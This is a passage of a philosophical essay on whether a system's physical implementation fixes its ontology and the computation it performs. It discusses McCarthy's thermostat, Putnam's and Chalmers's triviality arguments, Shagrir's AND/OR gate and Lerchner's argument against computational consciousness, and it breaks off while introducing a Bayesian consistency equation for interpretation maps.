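# Whether a system's ontology can be objectively determined from its physical implementation

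## What it means for physics to fix a system's ontology

People often describe a brain, an animal or a machine as having a model that divides its surroundings into kinds of things. A frog's model might contain flies and shadows, and a warehouse robot's might contain shelves and pallets. Philosophers of mind ask whether the physical facts about the system settle what its model contains, or whether an observer has to choose among several equally good interpretations.

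People can agree on all the physics of a thermostat and still disagree about what its states represent. Many thermostats sense heat with a strip of two metals, joined back to back, that expand at different rates. Warmth makes the strip curl, and UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip* shows its end moving much further than either layer lengthens. In a thermostat, this movement works a switch. When the strip is in the position that turns the heating on, its state could be about the room being too cold, the strip having a certain bend, or the residents being uncomfortable. As long as all goes well, these three readings are true or false together. But if someone holds a candle under the strip in a cold room, the heating goes off, which is a mistake if the state is about the room but not if it is about the strip. If the residents instead put on thick coats, the comfort reading becomes false while the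 other two remain true.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) treated a simple thermostat's beliefs as being about the room. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. He also mentioned a second scheme, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and thought it unclear which was better. He denied that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", and wrote that the inner structure of the sentence expressing the belief belongs to our language, not to the device. So one can ascribe the belief in English without supposing that the thermostat has a category for rooms.

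Here, a system's ontology means the kinds of things, properties and relations into which its world model divides the world, whereas in philosophy "ontology" usually means the study of what exists. A world model is a set of internal states that represent the state of the surroundings and change as inputs arrive. An astronomer who believed in crystalline spheres had spheres in his ontology although the sky contains none. The formal theory of belief in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) allows a system's beliefs to be consistent but wrong. The paper describes machines that one can interpret as treating their inputs as independent samples from a fixed source when the inputs actually depend on one another.

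### States, inputs and interpretation maps

By a system's physical implementation, philosophers mean its physical states and the laws by which they change, including how they would change under inputs that never in fact arrive. A state machine is a more abstract description of the same thing. It consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and input. (Virgo and his colleagues let the rule give probabilities for the next state; the thermostat does not need them.) McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, off when it is a degree above, and in between leaves the heating as it was. With the position of the strip included in the state, that makes four states:

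| State now | After low input | After middling input | After high input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: strip at cold end, heating on | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2: strip in middle, heating on | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3: strip in middle, heating off | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: strip at hot end, heating off | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The words in the table are for the reader's convenience. Replacing "low" with "a" and "heating on" with "b" does not change the pattern of transitions.

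An interpretation map is a function that assigns a content to each state, where the content is what the state is about and how the state represents it. McCarthy's three beliefs make up such a map, which assigns "the room is too cold" to state 1, "the room is OK" to states 2 and 3, and "the room is too hot" to state 4. Another map differs only in assigning "the room is OK and was last too cold" to state 2 and "the room is OK and was last too hot" to state 3. If the inputs track the room, both maps assign true contents, because the machine enters state 2 only from the cold end and state 3 only from the hot end. But only the second map gives the thermostat an ontology that includes the past.

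Interpretation maps are easy to construct. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) ascribed to the lectern in his lecture room the belief that it stood at the centre of the civilized world and the desire to remain there. He correctly predicted that it would stay put, but he rejected the ascription because he had known beforehand what the lectern would do and had tailored the belief to fit. A map therefore has to meet some further condition to be informative about the system. McCarthy listed fairly loose conditions: the beliefs should be as consistent as possible, should change reasonably as the state changes, and should be no more numerous than the behaviour requires. Virgo and colleagues impose a consistency equation, under which the belief assigned after an input must match the result of correctly updating the earlier belief.

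More than one map may meet whichever condition one adopts. In that case, the choice of map belongs to the observer and not to the system, according to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which builds on the same equation. Much of the dispute is about whether any defensible condition, applied to all the physical facts, is met by only one map.

### Supervenience, uniqueness and recoverability

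"Physics fixes what the thermostat's state is about" can mean that content supervenes on the physical facts, that the physical facts allow only one reading, or that someone who knew the facts could work out the reading. Writers often switch between these claims, though the arguments for them are quite different.

One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last microphysical detail. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the microphysics of the canvas. But the copy is not a painting by El Greco, so authorship does not supervene on the microphysics. Almost everyone, including dualists, accepts some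 version of the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical. They disagree about whether a mental difference without a physical difference is ruled out by a law of nature or by something as strong as logic.

Supervenience can hold even when the physical facts don't settle on a single correct interpretation, as Lewis (1974) pointed out in *Radical Interpretation*. Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing else specific to him, and has to "solve for the rest": what Karl believes, desires and means. He presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in these respects, but added that there might be two equally correct ways to resolve some indeterminacy, so long as both were available for both Karls. Similarly, if two thermostats are identical atom for atom, and so are the houses they are in, then whenever the room reading and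 the strip reading are equally good for one thermostat, they are equally good for the other. There is then no difference in content without a physical difference, but there is no single right reading either. Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, called supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself" and thought the interesting question was why it holds.

Uniqueness is the stronger claim that the physical facts allow only one reading, without any choice by an observer. Lewis declined to prove it, but stated as a creed that if anyone showed him two different solutions that perfectly fitted all the known constraints, he would conclude that a constraint was still missing. This is more a research policy than an argument, since no example could count against it. Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis drew on, took the opposite view. Rawling reports that Davidson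 thought the constraints on interpretation do not force uniqueness, and that there may be infinitely many interpretations that respect them.

McCarthy and Dennett both expected the problem to shrink as systems grow. McCarthy compared it to a cryptogram, for which people almost never find two solutions unless the text is very short, as it is in the case of a thermostat. Dennett imagined adding parts to a thermostat, such as eyes that can pick out shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until a unique interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". Dennett thus concedes that uniqueness is not strictly guaranteed. McCarthy also argued that if radically different and equally good ascriptions existed for systems of practical interest, people would run into ambiguities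 about their own acquaintances that they could not resolve. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who share a language and a set of habits for reading one another will agree whether or not some other scheme would have done equally well.

He also proposed that when there are several good maps, we should credit a system with a belief only if every reasonably good map assigns it. This rule might preserve most of a person's ordinary beliefs, but it leaves the thermostat with no beliefs if the room, strip and comfort readings all count as reasonably good.

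Even if more than one interpretation fit a system, interpretation would not be a matter of taste. Dennett argued that an observer is free to treat a system as a believer or not, but that how well this treatment predicts the system's behaviour is an objective matter. Whether two rival schemes predict about equally well is also an objective matter.

Recoverability adds that a person who had the physical facts could find the reading. Lewis said his question about Karl was "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find them out, and his imaginary knower would not mind trying every possible solution in turn. Such a search grows quickly. With McCarthy's three sentences and four states, there are 3⁴, or 81, ways to assign one sentence to each state. With a hundred states, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷. Even if only one of them meets the conditions, there may be no shortcut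 to finding it. For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but no one has published a way to find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time when they run to many hundreds of digits. Encryption makes it possible to build systems that are deliberately hard to read in the same way.

Besides the effort required, another obstacle is that a person might know all of the physics but lack the principle that connects it to content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of reduction that one set of properties can supervene on another as a matter of logical necessity even if no one can know this a priori, that is, by reasoning alone.

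### Which facts, and how much precision

All three claims depend on which physical facts the base includes. Narrow facts concern only the system's interior, while wide facts also include its environment and history. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different inputs and outputs. The table of four states would stay the same, but nobody would still say that state 1 is about a cold room. If that is right, what the state is about does not supervene on the narrow facts, though it may still supervene on the wide ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the dollar bill as a parallel. The shapes on the paper depend only on how the ink is arranged, but whether the paper is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where.

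Philosophers disagree about how far minds, like the dollar, depend on their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that does not depend on the individual's environment, and philosophers dispute whether any exists. Lewis had included Karl's physical history in the base from the start, along with what Karl absorbs from his surroundings and the causal dependences among the facts. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had still stated the problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl alone even though there are others of his kind.

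Virgo and colleagues' formal results concern narrow facts. They found that a machine can have several consistent interpretations that are not equivalent, and that no one can tell them apart by looking only at its internal dynamics. In a footnote, they left open that a designer's intention, or evolution, might single out one of the interpretations. But wide facts don't necessarily settle the matter either. Knowing that the device hangs in a living room rules out the water tank, but the air, the strip and the residents are all in the living room and connected to the switch.

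If the physical facts determine content up to a relabelling, they determine everything one could reasonably want. One thermometer reads 0 where another reads 32, but this doesn't make the freezing point of water indeterminate. Davidson thought that much of the indeterminacy in interpretation was like this, with several notations for one set of facts. McCarthy likewise let the sentences in his belief predicate be in English or French, whichever was convenient. The room and strip interpretations differ by more than a relabelling, since the candle makes one false and leaves the other true.

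Two readings of a system can be true in exactly the same possible circumstances and still differ in ontology. "The room is cold now" and "the present slice of the room's history is cold" have the same truth conditions, but the first is about a lasting room and the second is about a brief slice. Counting readings as the same whenever their truth conditions match may be enough for beliefs, but it is too permissive for ontology. Lewis readily accepted this kind of indeterminacy. He thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of their parts open, at least if the only further demand is for a simple and systematic grammar. This was a minor problem for him because he was mainly interested in beliefs, desires and truth conditions. It is a larger problem for someone asking what kinds of things a system's model contains, since the answer depends on what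 the parts mean.

Whether physics fixes a system's ontology affects whether the system's beliefs are facts about it alone. Dennett described two views of belief that people tend to treat as the only options. In one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter about which observers can be right or wrong. In the other, it is more like having style, and whether someone has it depends on the interests of the person asking. If the physical facts allow only one reading, a frog's belief about a fly is a fact about the frog, but if they allow many, the choice of one is partly a fact about whoever is studying the frog.

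The question matters more for theories of consciousness on which being conscious consists in carrying out a certain computation or having a certain kind of representation. Such theories need a definite answer about which computation a brain carries out. Otherwise, whether a person is in pain would depend on how an observer chose to describe their neurons, and hardly anyone will accept that about their own pain. The triviality arguments call this answer into question because they conclude that nearly every physical system meets the usual conditions for computing nearly anything.

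## Whether the physical facts fix which computation is performed

Hilary Putnam published the best-known triviality argument in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. He offered it as a proof of the theorem that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is a state machine with a finite number of states, and a system is open if outside influences such as light and gravity reach it. A rock is an ordinary open system, so if the theorem is true, a rock runs every finite automaton, including any that a human brain runs. People who think that running the right automaton is enough for having a mind would then have to accept that rocks have minds. Putnam concluded instead that having a mind doesn't consist in running an automaton.

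### Putnam's rock

Putnam's example was an automaton with no inputs and two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. Over seven steps it goes through the sequence ABABABA. He set out to show that any ordinary object, such as a rock, goes through the same sequence between 12:00 and 12:07.

Chalmers (1996) quotes Putnam's proof and examines it step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The proof assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam argued for this on the grounds that radiation and gravity from some natural clock reach every ordinary object and keep changing it slightly. Chalmers thought that influences from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he accepted the assumption because the result would be striking enough even if it held only for objects that never repeat a state. Putnam also assumed that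 physical quantities change continuously, but he needed this only to argue that each of the rock's states causes the next.

He then divided the seven minutes into seven intervals. He let s₁ be the set of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. Because the rock never repeats a total state, no total state belongs to two of these sets. Finally, he defined a state *a*, which the rock is in whenever its total state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a state *b*, which covers s₂, s₄ and s₆. Mapping *a* to A and *b* to B gives the sequence he wanted:

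| Minute starting at | Set of total states | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | *a* | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | *b* | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | *a* | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | *b* | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | *a* | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | *b* | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | *a* | A |

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. If the automaton went through ABCCCCC, Putnam would map s₁ to A, s₂ to B, and the remaining five sets to C. Each state is a fixed set of physical configurations, and the times only pick out which ones. The states therefore don't change their meaning with time, contrary to what some critics have thought. If the rock later returned to one of the s₃ configurations, it would again be in state *a*.

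John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, in much less detail. He thought that under the right interpretation the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. He concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physics and that a system computes something only relative to an observer.

Putnam's map is tailored to a known result, like the belief that Dennett ascribed to his lectern. To write the map for the rock, someone first has to work out the automaton's run and then copy it into the definitions of *a* and *b*. Whoever writes the map does all of the computing, so the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would ask whether having the rock saves anyone any work.

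### Transitions that did not happen

Many people first object that *a* and *b* are not real states of the rock, because they group configurations that have nothing in common. Chalmers did not rely on this objection because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such states. He thought the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

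Chalmers's own objection was about what the rock would have done in other circumstances. For a system to implement an automaton in which A leads to B, he required that whenever the system is in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it goes on to a state that maps to B. He argued that doing so once is not enough, just as there would be no law of gravity if bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 on a single day because of some unusual conditions.

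The rock fails this test even for the transitions it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have cooled a little and might have ended up in a configuration outside all seven sets. Putnam argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out each later state from the earlier one, but he also let this being know what the surroundings would do during the later minute. Chalmers replied that this information is illegitimate, because the earlier state is supposed to bring about the later one by itself or together with conditions at the earlier time.

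The rock also fails for states it never entered. Suppose the automaton has further states C, D and E, where C leads to D and D leads to E, but a run starting from A never reaches them. Nothing the rock did in its seven minutes corresponds to C, so nothing about the rock determines that it would have gone from C to D. Putnam matched the rock to a trace of the automaton, which is the list of states it goes through on one run. Many different automata share the trace ABABABA, and the proof gives no reason to say that the rock implements one of them rather than merely going through a sequence they would all produce.

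Searle's wall example has the same problem on a larger scale. WordStar's transition table specifies what happens when the user presses any key at any point in any document. Even if someone found a sequence of molecular movements in the wall that matched one typing session, the wall would almost certainly not have responded correctly to a different key.

Putnam expected this kind of objection and answered that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar various possible worlds are to ours, and that similarity between worlds is vaguer than the notion it was supposed to clarify. This is a fair criticism of claims like "if the rock had not been in state *a*, it would not have gone into state *b*", which require deciding what the rock would have been like instead. But Chalmers's condition doesn't depend on similarity, because it covers every situation in which the system is in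 state *a*, however different from the actual one, except perhaps some extraordinary ones.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, stopped defending Putnam's theorem and argued for the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. This is enough for Bishop's argument if consciousness depends only on what actually happens. Chalmers mentions a related argument by Tim Maudlin, who imagined disabling a part of a machine that is idle during a particular run. This changes what the machine would have done with other inputs, and so changes which automaton it implements. But it is hard to believe that disconnecting an idle part could make a conscious experience disappear.

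The argument is a real problem for the view that consciousness consists in computation, but much less of one for the claim that the physical facts fix which computation a system performs, since those facts include how the system would respond to other inputs. The argument also has little bearing on world models. A world model has to change as inputs arrive, so a system that could only go through one sequence of states would not have one.

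### Clocks, dials and memories

After refuting the proof, Chalmers showed how to repair it by adding two simple devices to the physical system. One is a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, a part with many possible settings that stays where someone sets it. Marks on a rock would do as a dial.

Suppose the clock starts at 1, the dial is at 1, and the automaton is the five-state one in which E leads back to A. Write [3, 2] for the state in which the clock is at 3 and the dial at 2. Chalmers's recipe maps [1, 1] to A, [2, 1] to B, [3, 1] to A again, and so on. Since this never reaches C, he uses the next setting of the dial and maps [1, 2] to C, [2, 2] to D, [3, 2] to E and [4, 2] to A. Under this mapping, if the system had been in a state that maps to C, it would have gone on to a state that maps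 to D, because the clock would have moved forward and the dial would have stayed put. The last state of the clock has no successor, but a clock that never runs out of states avoids that problem, and Chalmers thought such a clock realistic for continuous systems.

So any system with such a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers took this as a reason to stop describing minds with automata of that kind. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so the structure is just one or more lines of states that end in loops, which even a wind-up toy has. Inputs are needed to describe how a person's life could have gone differently if different things had happened to them.

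Putnam also made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since he accepted that a rock's inputs and outputs can't be mapped to just anything. He claimed that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that input-output behaviour. For example, one machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The two have the same input-output behaviour, but the second does far more. If Putnam was right, the simple machine implements the prime tester too. Functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role inside the system, would then amount to behaviourism, on which only outward dispositions matter.

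As it stands, this second proof fails for the same reason as the first. It matches the system's states to the automaton's for the inputs that arrived, but leaves open what would have happened with others. Chalmers repaired it by adding a memory that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Each memory state can then be mapped to the state that the automaton would have reached after that sequence, so the mapping is also correct for inputs that never arrived. With this memory, and a dial to supply any states that the mapping misses, the machine that always outputs 0 satisfies every condition for implementing the prime tester. Likewise, two people who behave in the same way would implement the same automata if each of them carried a video camera and a dial.

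This result is more troubling than the one about the rock because Chalmers's condition on other possible inputs doesn't rule it out. So *Triviality arguments about computational implementation* (Sprevak 2018), a survey, treats Chalmers's construction as a triviality argument alongside those of Searle and Putnam. Godfrey-Smith added another in *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009). He thought that functionalists could resist all of them only by giving up some of the independence they usually claim for functional descriptions. If having a belief depends partly on how similar its physical realisations are to one another, then having the right pattern of causes is no longer enough.

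### Separately realised parts

Chalmers thought the remaining trouble arose because an ordinary automaton's states have no internal structure. The prime tester's state would be "state 4,017", although a real prime tester has one part that holds the number, another the divisor it is trying, and another the remainder. He therefore proposed describing minds with "combinatorial state automata". Each state is a list of values, one for each part, and the rules determine each part's next value from the present values and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

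A memory of past inputs no longer helps. Suppose one rule is that part one takes on the value part two just had, and each part of the physical system only records its inputs. When a new input arrives, part one adds it to its record, and the map has to translate this longer record into part two's old value. If part two had held a different value, part one would have ended up with the same record, but the map would have had to translate it into that other value. No map can translate the same record into two different values. In the prime tester, changing the divisor has to change the next remainder, and nothing in a pocket camera responds that way.

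One construction meets even this condition. If every part copies down the complete state of all the parts at each step, its record contains enough information for the map to work. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step. Chalmers calculated that after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer than at the start. An automaton that could plausibly be the basis of a mind has many more than three parts, and a system of this kind running at the speed of a brain would be larger than the known universe within a fraction of a second.

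Chalmers concluded that no physically possible system could meet his conditions in this way. He admitted that his definition still counts the copying system as an implementation when it shouldn't. He suggested requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out what "uniform" would mean. His definition is therefore correct for any system we will encounter, but doesn't fully capture what is wrong with the trivial ones.

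The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data around, so the same variable sits in different places at different times. But the requirement can't simply be dropped, because if a "part" could be any grouping of the whole system's states, a system that implemented the unstructured version of an automaton would automatically have all the parts of the structured one. Chalmers left open whether some looser form of independence is enough.

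Together, Chalmers's conditions rule out the vast majority of computations for any given system. They don't reduce the number to one, and he did not want them to. Everything implements an automaton with a single state, a computer can run several programs at once, and a brain presumably implements different automata at different levels of detail. He thought this harmless because whether a system implements a given automaton is objective, even if an observer chooses which of its automata to talk about. If two of a system's automata were each sufficient for a mind, he would accept that there were two minds.

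### A gate that computes both AND and OR

The philosopher Oron Shagrir showed in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) how easily two equally detailed descriptions of a system can differ on which function it has. This is more worrying than a choice between a coarse and a detailed description of the same process, which seems harmless.

His device has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying a voltage that is low (under 2.5 volts), middling (from 2.5 to 5 volts) or high (over 5 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middling otherwise. To describe the device as a logic gate, one has to sort the three ranges into 0s and 1s. If the ranges are kept in order, 1 can stand for either high voltages alone or both middling and high voltages.

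| The two inputs, in either order | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middling and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, middling | middling | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | middling | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middling, middling | middling | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| middling, high | middling | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
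| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. In the fourth column, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both descriptions hold for every possible pair of inputs, the wires are separate regions, and nobody has to know the inputs in advance. Each description therefore satisfies all of Chalmers's conditions without relying on the kind of trick that Putnam used.

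A simpler kind of ambiguity affects ordinary gates with only two ranges. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high stands for 1. If high stands for 0, its output is 1 whenever either input is 1, so it computes OR. This is little more than relabelling, because anyone who knows one description can recover the other by swapping the symbols. The swap also leaves some functions unchanged. For example, a gate that turns low into high and high into low computes NOT under either assignment.

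Shagrir's two descriptions, by contrast, cannot be translated into each other, because each leaves out a distinction that the other keeps. An output of 0 on the AND description could be either low or middling, and the OR description depends on that difference.

Shagrir concluded that facts outside the device, especially facts about what its states represent, decide which function counts as its computation. Suppose the output wire leads to a lamp that comes on above 5 volts. The difference between low and middling outputs then has no effect on anything, and it is natural to say that the device computes AND. If the lamp came on above 2.5 volts instead, it would be natural to say OR. Engineers and biologists usually decide what a component is for in this way. But the surroundings need not single out one function. If the same wire leads to a lamp that comes on above 5 volts and a bell that rings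 above 2.5, both functions matter, and it is fair to say that the device computes both.

On Shagrir's view, it would also be circular to work out from a brain's physics which computation it performs and then derive from the computation what the brain's states are about. If what the states are about helps determine which computation the brain performs, we would need some other way to find out what they are about.

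Joe Dewhurst took the opposite side in *Individuation without Representation* (2018). He argued that a device's computational identity lies below the level of logical labels, in how it transforms one physically distinguishable kind of state into another. For Shagrir's device, the first two columns of the table would describe this transformation. AND and OR are then two ways of using the device, and neither is a better description of what it is. The drawback is that two gates may count as computationally different even if every engineer calls both AND gates, because one uses high voltages for 1 and the other uses low voltages.

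An observer who describes only the first two columns has not chosen between the two groupings. The observer does not choose the three ranges either, provided that the device responds in the same way to 6 volts as to 9. Kanai and Ma's canonical structure, the smallest state machine that reproduces everything a system would do, also keeps all three ranges, as long as the three outputs count as different.

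Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argued in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that, except in special cases, the dynamics of a physical system do not determine which function it computes. They warned neuroscientists to be careful about explaining what a group of neurons does by naming a function. They also saw a possible benefit, since one neural structure might serve several cognitive purposes by computing a different function for each. Their view is compatible with much of what Dewhurst says. The physical facts about the gate fix its complete pattern of responses, including that the pattern contains both AND and OR, but they do not make either one *the* function that the gate computes.

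### Lerchner's argument from the mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, goes further and argues that there is no computation at all without a conscious being to interpret it. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but writes in his own name. His target is the view that a system is conscious if it runs the right computation, whatever its material. The argument has five steps:

1. A physical system implements a computation only under a map from its physical states to abstract states.
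2. At the scale of chips and cells, physical quantities vary continuously. Physics does not supply the finite set of symbols into which the map sorts them.
3. The abstract states are concepts. Only a being with experiences can have concepts, because it forms them by picking out what its experiences have in common.
4. The map therefore exists only in the mind of an experiencing agent, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker. Without a mapmaker there are continuous physical events but no computation.
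5. Since computation presupposes experience, no amount of computation can produce experience.

Lerchner accepts that machines have stable states, such as a transistor settling at 5 volts, and calls this discretization. He thinks physics cannot provide "alphabetization", a mapmaker's decision to treat a whole range of voltages as one symbol, such as 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has decided to ignore it. He infers that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

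This inference confuses how people label the voltages in Shagrir's device with how the device responds to them. Somebody has to choose whether to write 0 or 1 for a middling voltage. But the output would be high only when both inputs were high, and the device would respond to 6 volts as it does to 9, even if nobody had ever heard of logic gates. An engineer who ignores the difference between 6 and 9 volts is ignoring a difference that doesn't affect the device's response.

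Lerchner's example of a clock has the same weakness. Lerchner writes that a mechanical clock computes the time only because someone maps the angles of its hands to times of day, and that otherwise it is just moving metal. The metal alone doesn't determine that a position of the hands means "three in the afternoon", but the gears make the minute hand go round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand, however anyone reads the clock.

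Lerchner's main illustration is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. He says the sequence could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a series of stock prices, or noise, depending on the key an observer uses. The stock prices show how content can remain open while the pattern stays the same. If each voltage stands for one price, the prices change and repeat exactly where the voltages do. But no key that assigns one note to each voltage can also produce the melody backwards. If a tune begins C C G G A A G, with one voltage for each note, then backwards it is G A A G G C C. The first two notes now differ, although the device has the same voltage at both steps. An observer would have to add something else that changes from step to step, such as a counter, which is how Chalmers's clock made trivial interpretations possible. Lerchner also specifies only one run of the device,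 and many different automata can produce the same run.

If a computation is a pattern of transitions, the fact that the labels are chosen does not imply that the computation is chosen. The inference does work under Lerchner's definition of computation as the manipulation of symbols that have meaning, because the meanings are then part of what has to be fixed. But his opponents can accept this definition and still hold that a system's pattern of causes and effects is what makes it conscious.

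Step 3 is just as important to the argument. An obvious objection to it is that clustering algorithms sort unlabelled data into groups, apparently without any experience, so machines seem able to form abstractions by themselves. Lerchner answers that such a group is only a dense region in a mathematical space, and that it becomes the concept of red only for someone whose experience of red unites its members. A functionalist will reject this answer because it assumes the very point in dispute, that having a concept takes more than sorting and using things in the right way.

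He also expects critics to ask who interprets the mapmaker's own brain. If brain states needed an interpreter before they could be concepts, a regress of interpreters would follow. Lerchner replies that there is no separate interpreter inside the head. The mapmaker is the whole organism, and its metabolism divides up its surroundings directly, without the organism choosing how. This stops the regress, but he also concedes by it that a physical process can sort continuous inputs into kinds without anyone to interpret it. He then has to explain why metabolism can do this and circuits can't. He says that an organism's concepts are physically made of its living processes, while a machine's symbols are tokens that someone has assigned. This assumes that a machine's states are only tokens, which is what he set out to show.

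Lerchner also argues that what a machine's symbols mean has no effect on what it does, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, and never because of pain. One could say the same of a neuron, which fires because of the voltage across its membrane. Lerchner would answer that an organism's experience *is* a physical state and so has that state's effects. Functionalists can give the same answer for machines if they take a machine's mental states to be physical states of the machine that play a certain role.

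Lerchner spends much of the rest of the paper answering people who think that newer machines escape his argument. He points out that neural networks, which some say work with continuous quantities instead of symbols, store those quantities as floating-point numbers drawn from a finite list. He adds that fully analogue chips would not help, because someone still has to identify one of their physical states as the output. Gualtiero Piccinini's theory defines a computation without reference to meanings, by how a mechanism handles "digits", which are states that the mechanism itself can tell apart. Lerchner replies that an outsider still has to group the mechanism's stable states into digits. In Shagrir's device, an outsider does choose between the two groupings, but the three ranges being grouped do not depend on an outsider.

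He says much the same about robots whose networks turn raw sensor readings directly into movements. He thinks the mapmaker's alphabet in these robots is "baked into the silicon architecture itself". But an alphabet built into the hardware is a physical feature of the hardware. The fact that a designer chose it doesn't make it depend on an observer today, just as a key's shape doesn't depend on the locksmith once the key is cut.

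The paper drew responses quickly. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) lists several manuscripts in circulation by late April 2026, including Alex Bogdan's *How Deep Is DeepMind on Consciousness?*, which expresses "respectful skepticism about strong impossibility claims". Scepticism about the proof is not evidence that computers can be conscious, and Lerchner's conclusion could be true even though his argument does not establish it. Chalmers regarded his account of implementation as the easy half of the work. His account makes the question of which automata a system implements an objective matter, but he found it plausible but not obvious that a mind arises from implementing the right one.

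Lerchner agrees that a robot with sensors and motors solves part of the problem of how symbols connect to the world, because its internal states come to correspond to things outside it. He denies that this correspondence gives the robot any experience of those things. If he is right about the correspondence, a warehouse robot's states could be about shelves whether or not the robot is conscious. But even a complete table of the voltages in the robot's circuits would not by itself show that its states are about shelves. Showing that requires a map that assigns beliefs to the states instead of 0s and 1s, and a condition that the map has to meet.

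## Interpretations as solutions of equations

Virgo and colleagues wrote their condition on interpretation maps as a functional equation, which is an equation whose unknown is a function instead of a number. A simple example is f(n + 1) = 2 × f(n), where n is a whole number. One solution is f(n) = 2ⁿ, which doubles at every step, and another is f(n) = 5 × 2ⁿ. Every solution has the form c × 2ⁿ for some constant c, so the equation settles how fast f grows but not where it starts. (Despite the name, functional equations have nothing to do with functionalism.)

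In the consistency equation, the machine's transitions are known and the interpretation map is the unknown. One can therefore check by calculation whether a proposed map solves the equation. But more than one map may solve it, just as both 2ⁿ and 5 × 2ⁿ solve the equation for f.

### The consistency equation

Suppose a machine in state y receives an input s and moves to state y′. An interpretation of the machine has two parts:

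- The map ψ assigns a belief to each state, in the form of a probability for each hypothesis about the outside world. The probability of hypothesis h in state y is ψ(h | y).
- The model φ specifies how likely each input would be if a given hypothesis were true. The probability of input s under hypothesis h is φ(s | h).

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It takes the old probability of h, multiplies it by how likely h made the input, and divides the result by how likely the input was overall. The consistency equation requires the belief assigned to the new state to be the one that this rule gives:

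ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) / P(s | y)

Here P(s | y) is the overall probability of the input, the sum of ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) over all hypotheses.

On the left, the machine updates its state and we interpret the new state. On the right, we interpret the old state and then apply Bayes' rule to the belief. The interpretation is consistent if both give the same belief for every starting state and every input.

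This version covers hypotheses about something fixed, such as a coin's bias. Virgo and colleagues also give a more general version for a changing world, which they call Bayesian filtering. In that version, the model also specifies how the world's hidden state is likely to change at each step, and the belief assigned to the machine's new state must be about the world's new state.

Consistent beliefs can be false because the actual world does not appear anywhere in the equation. The model φ belongs to the interpretation, and nothing requires it to match the process that really produces the inputs. Engineers sometimes want a stricter condition. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, call a robot's learned model physically interpretable if some function v translates its internal states into physical quantities, such as positions and speeds,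 and satisfies

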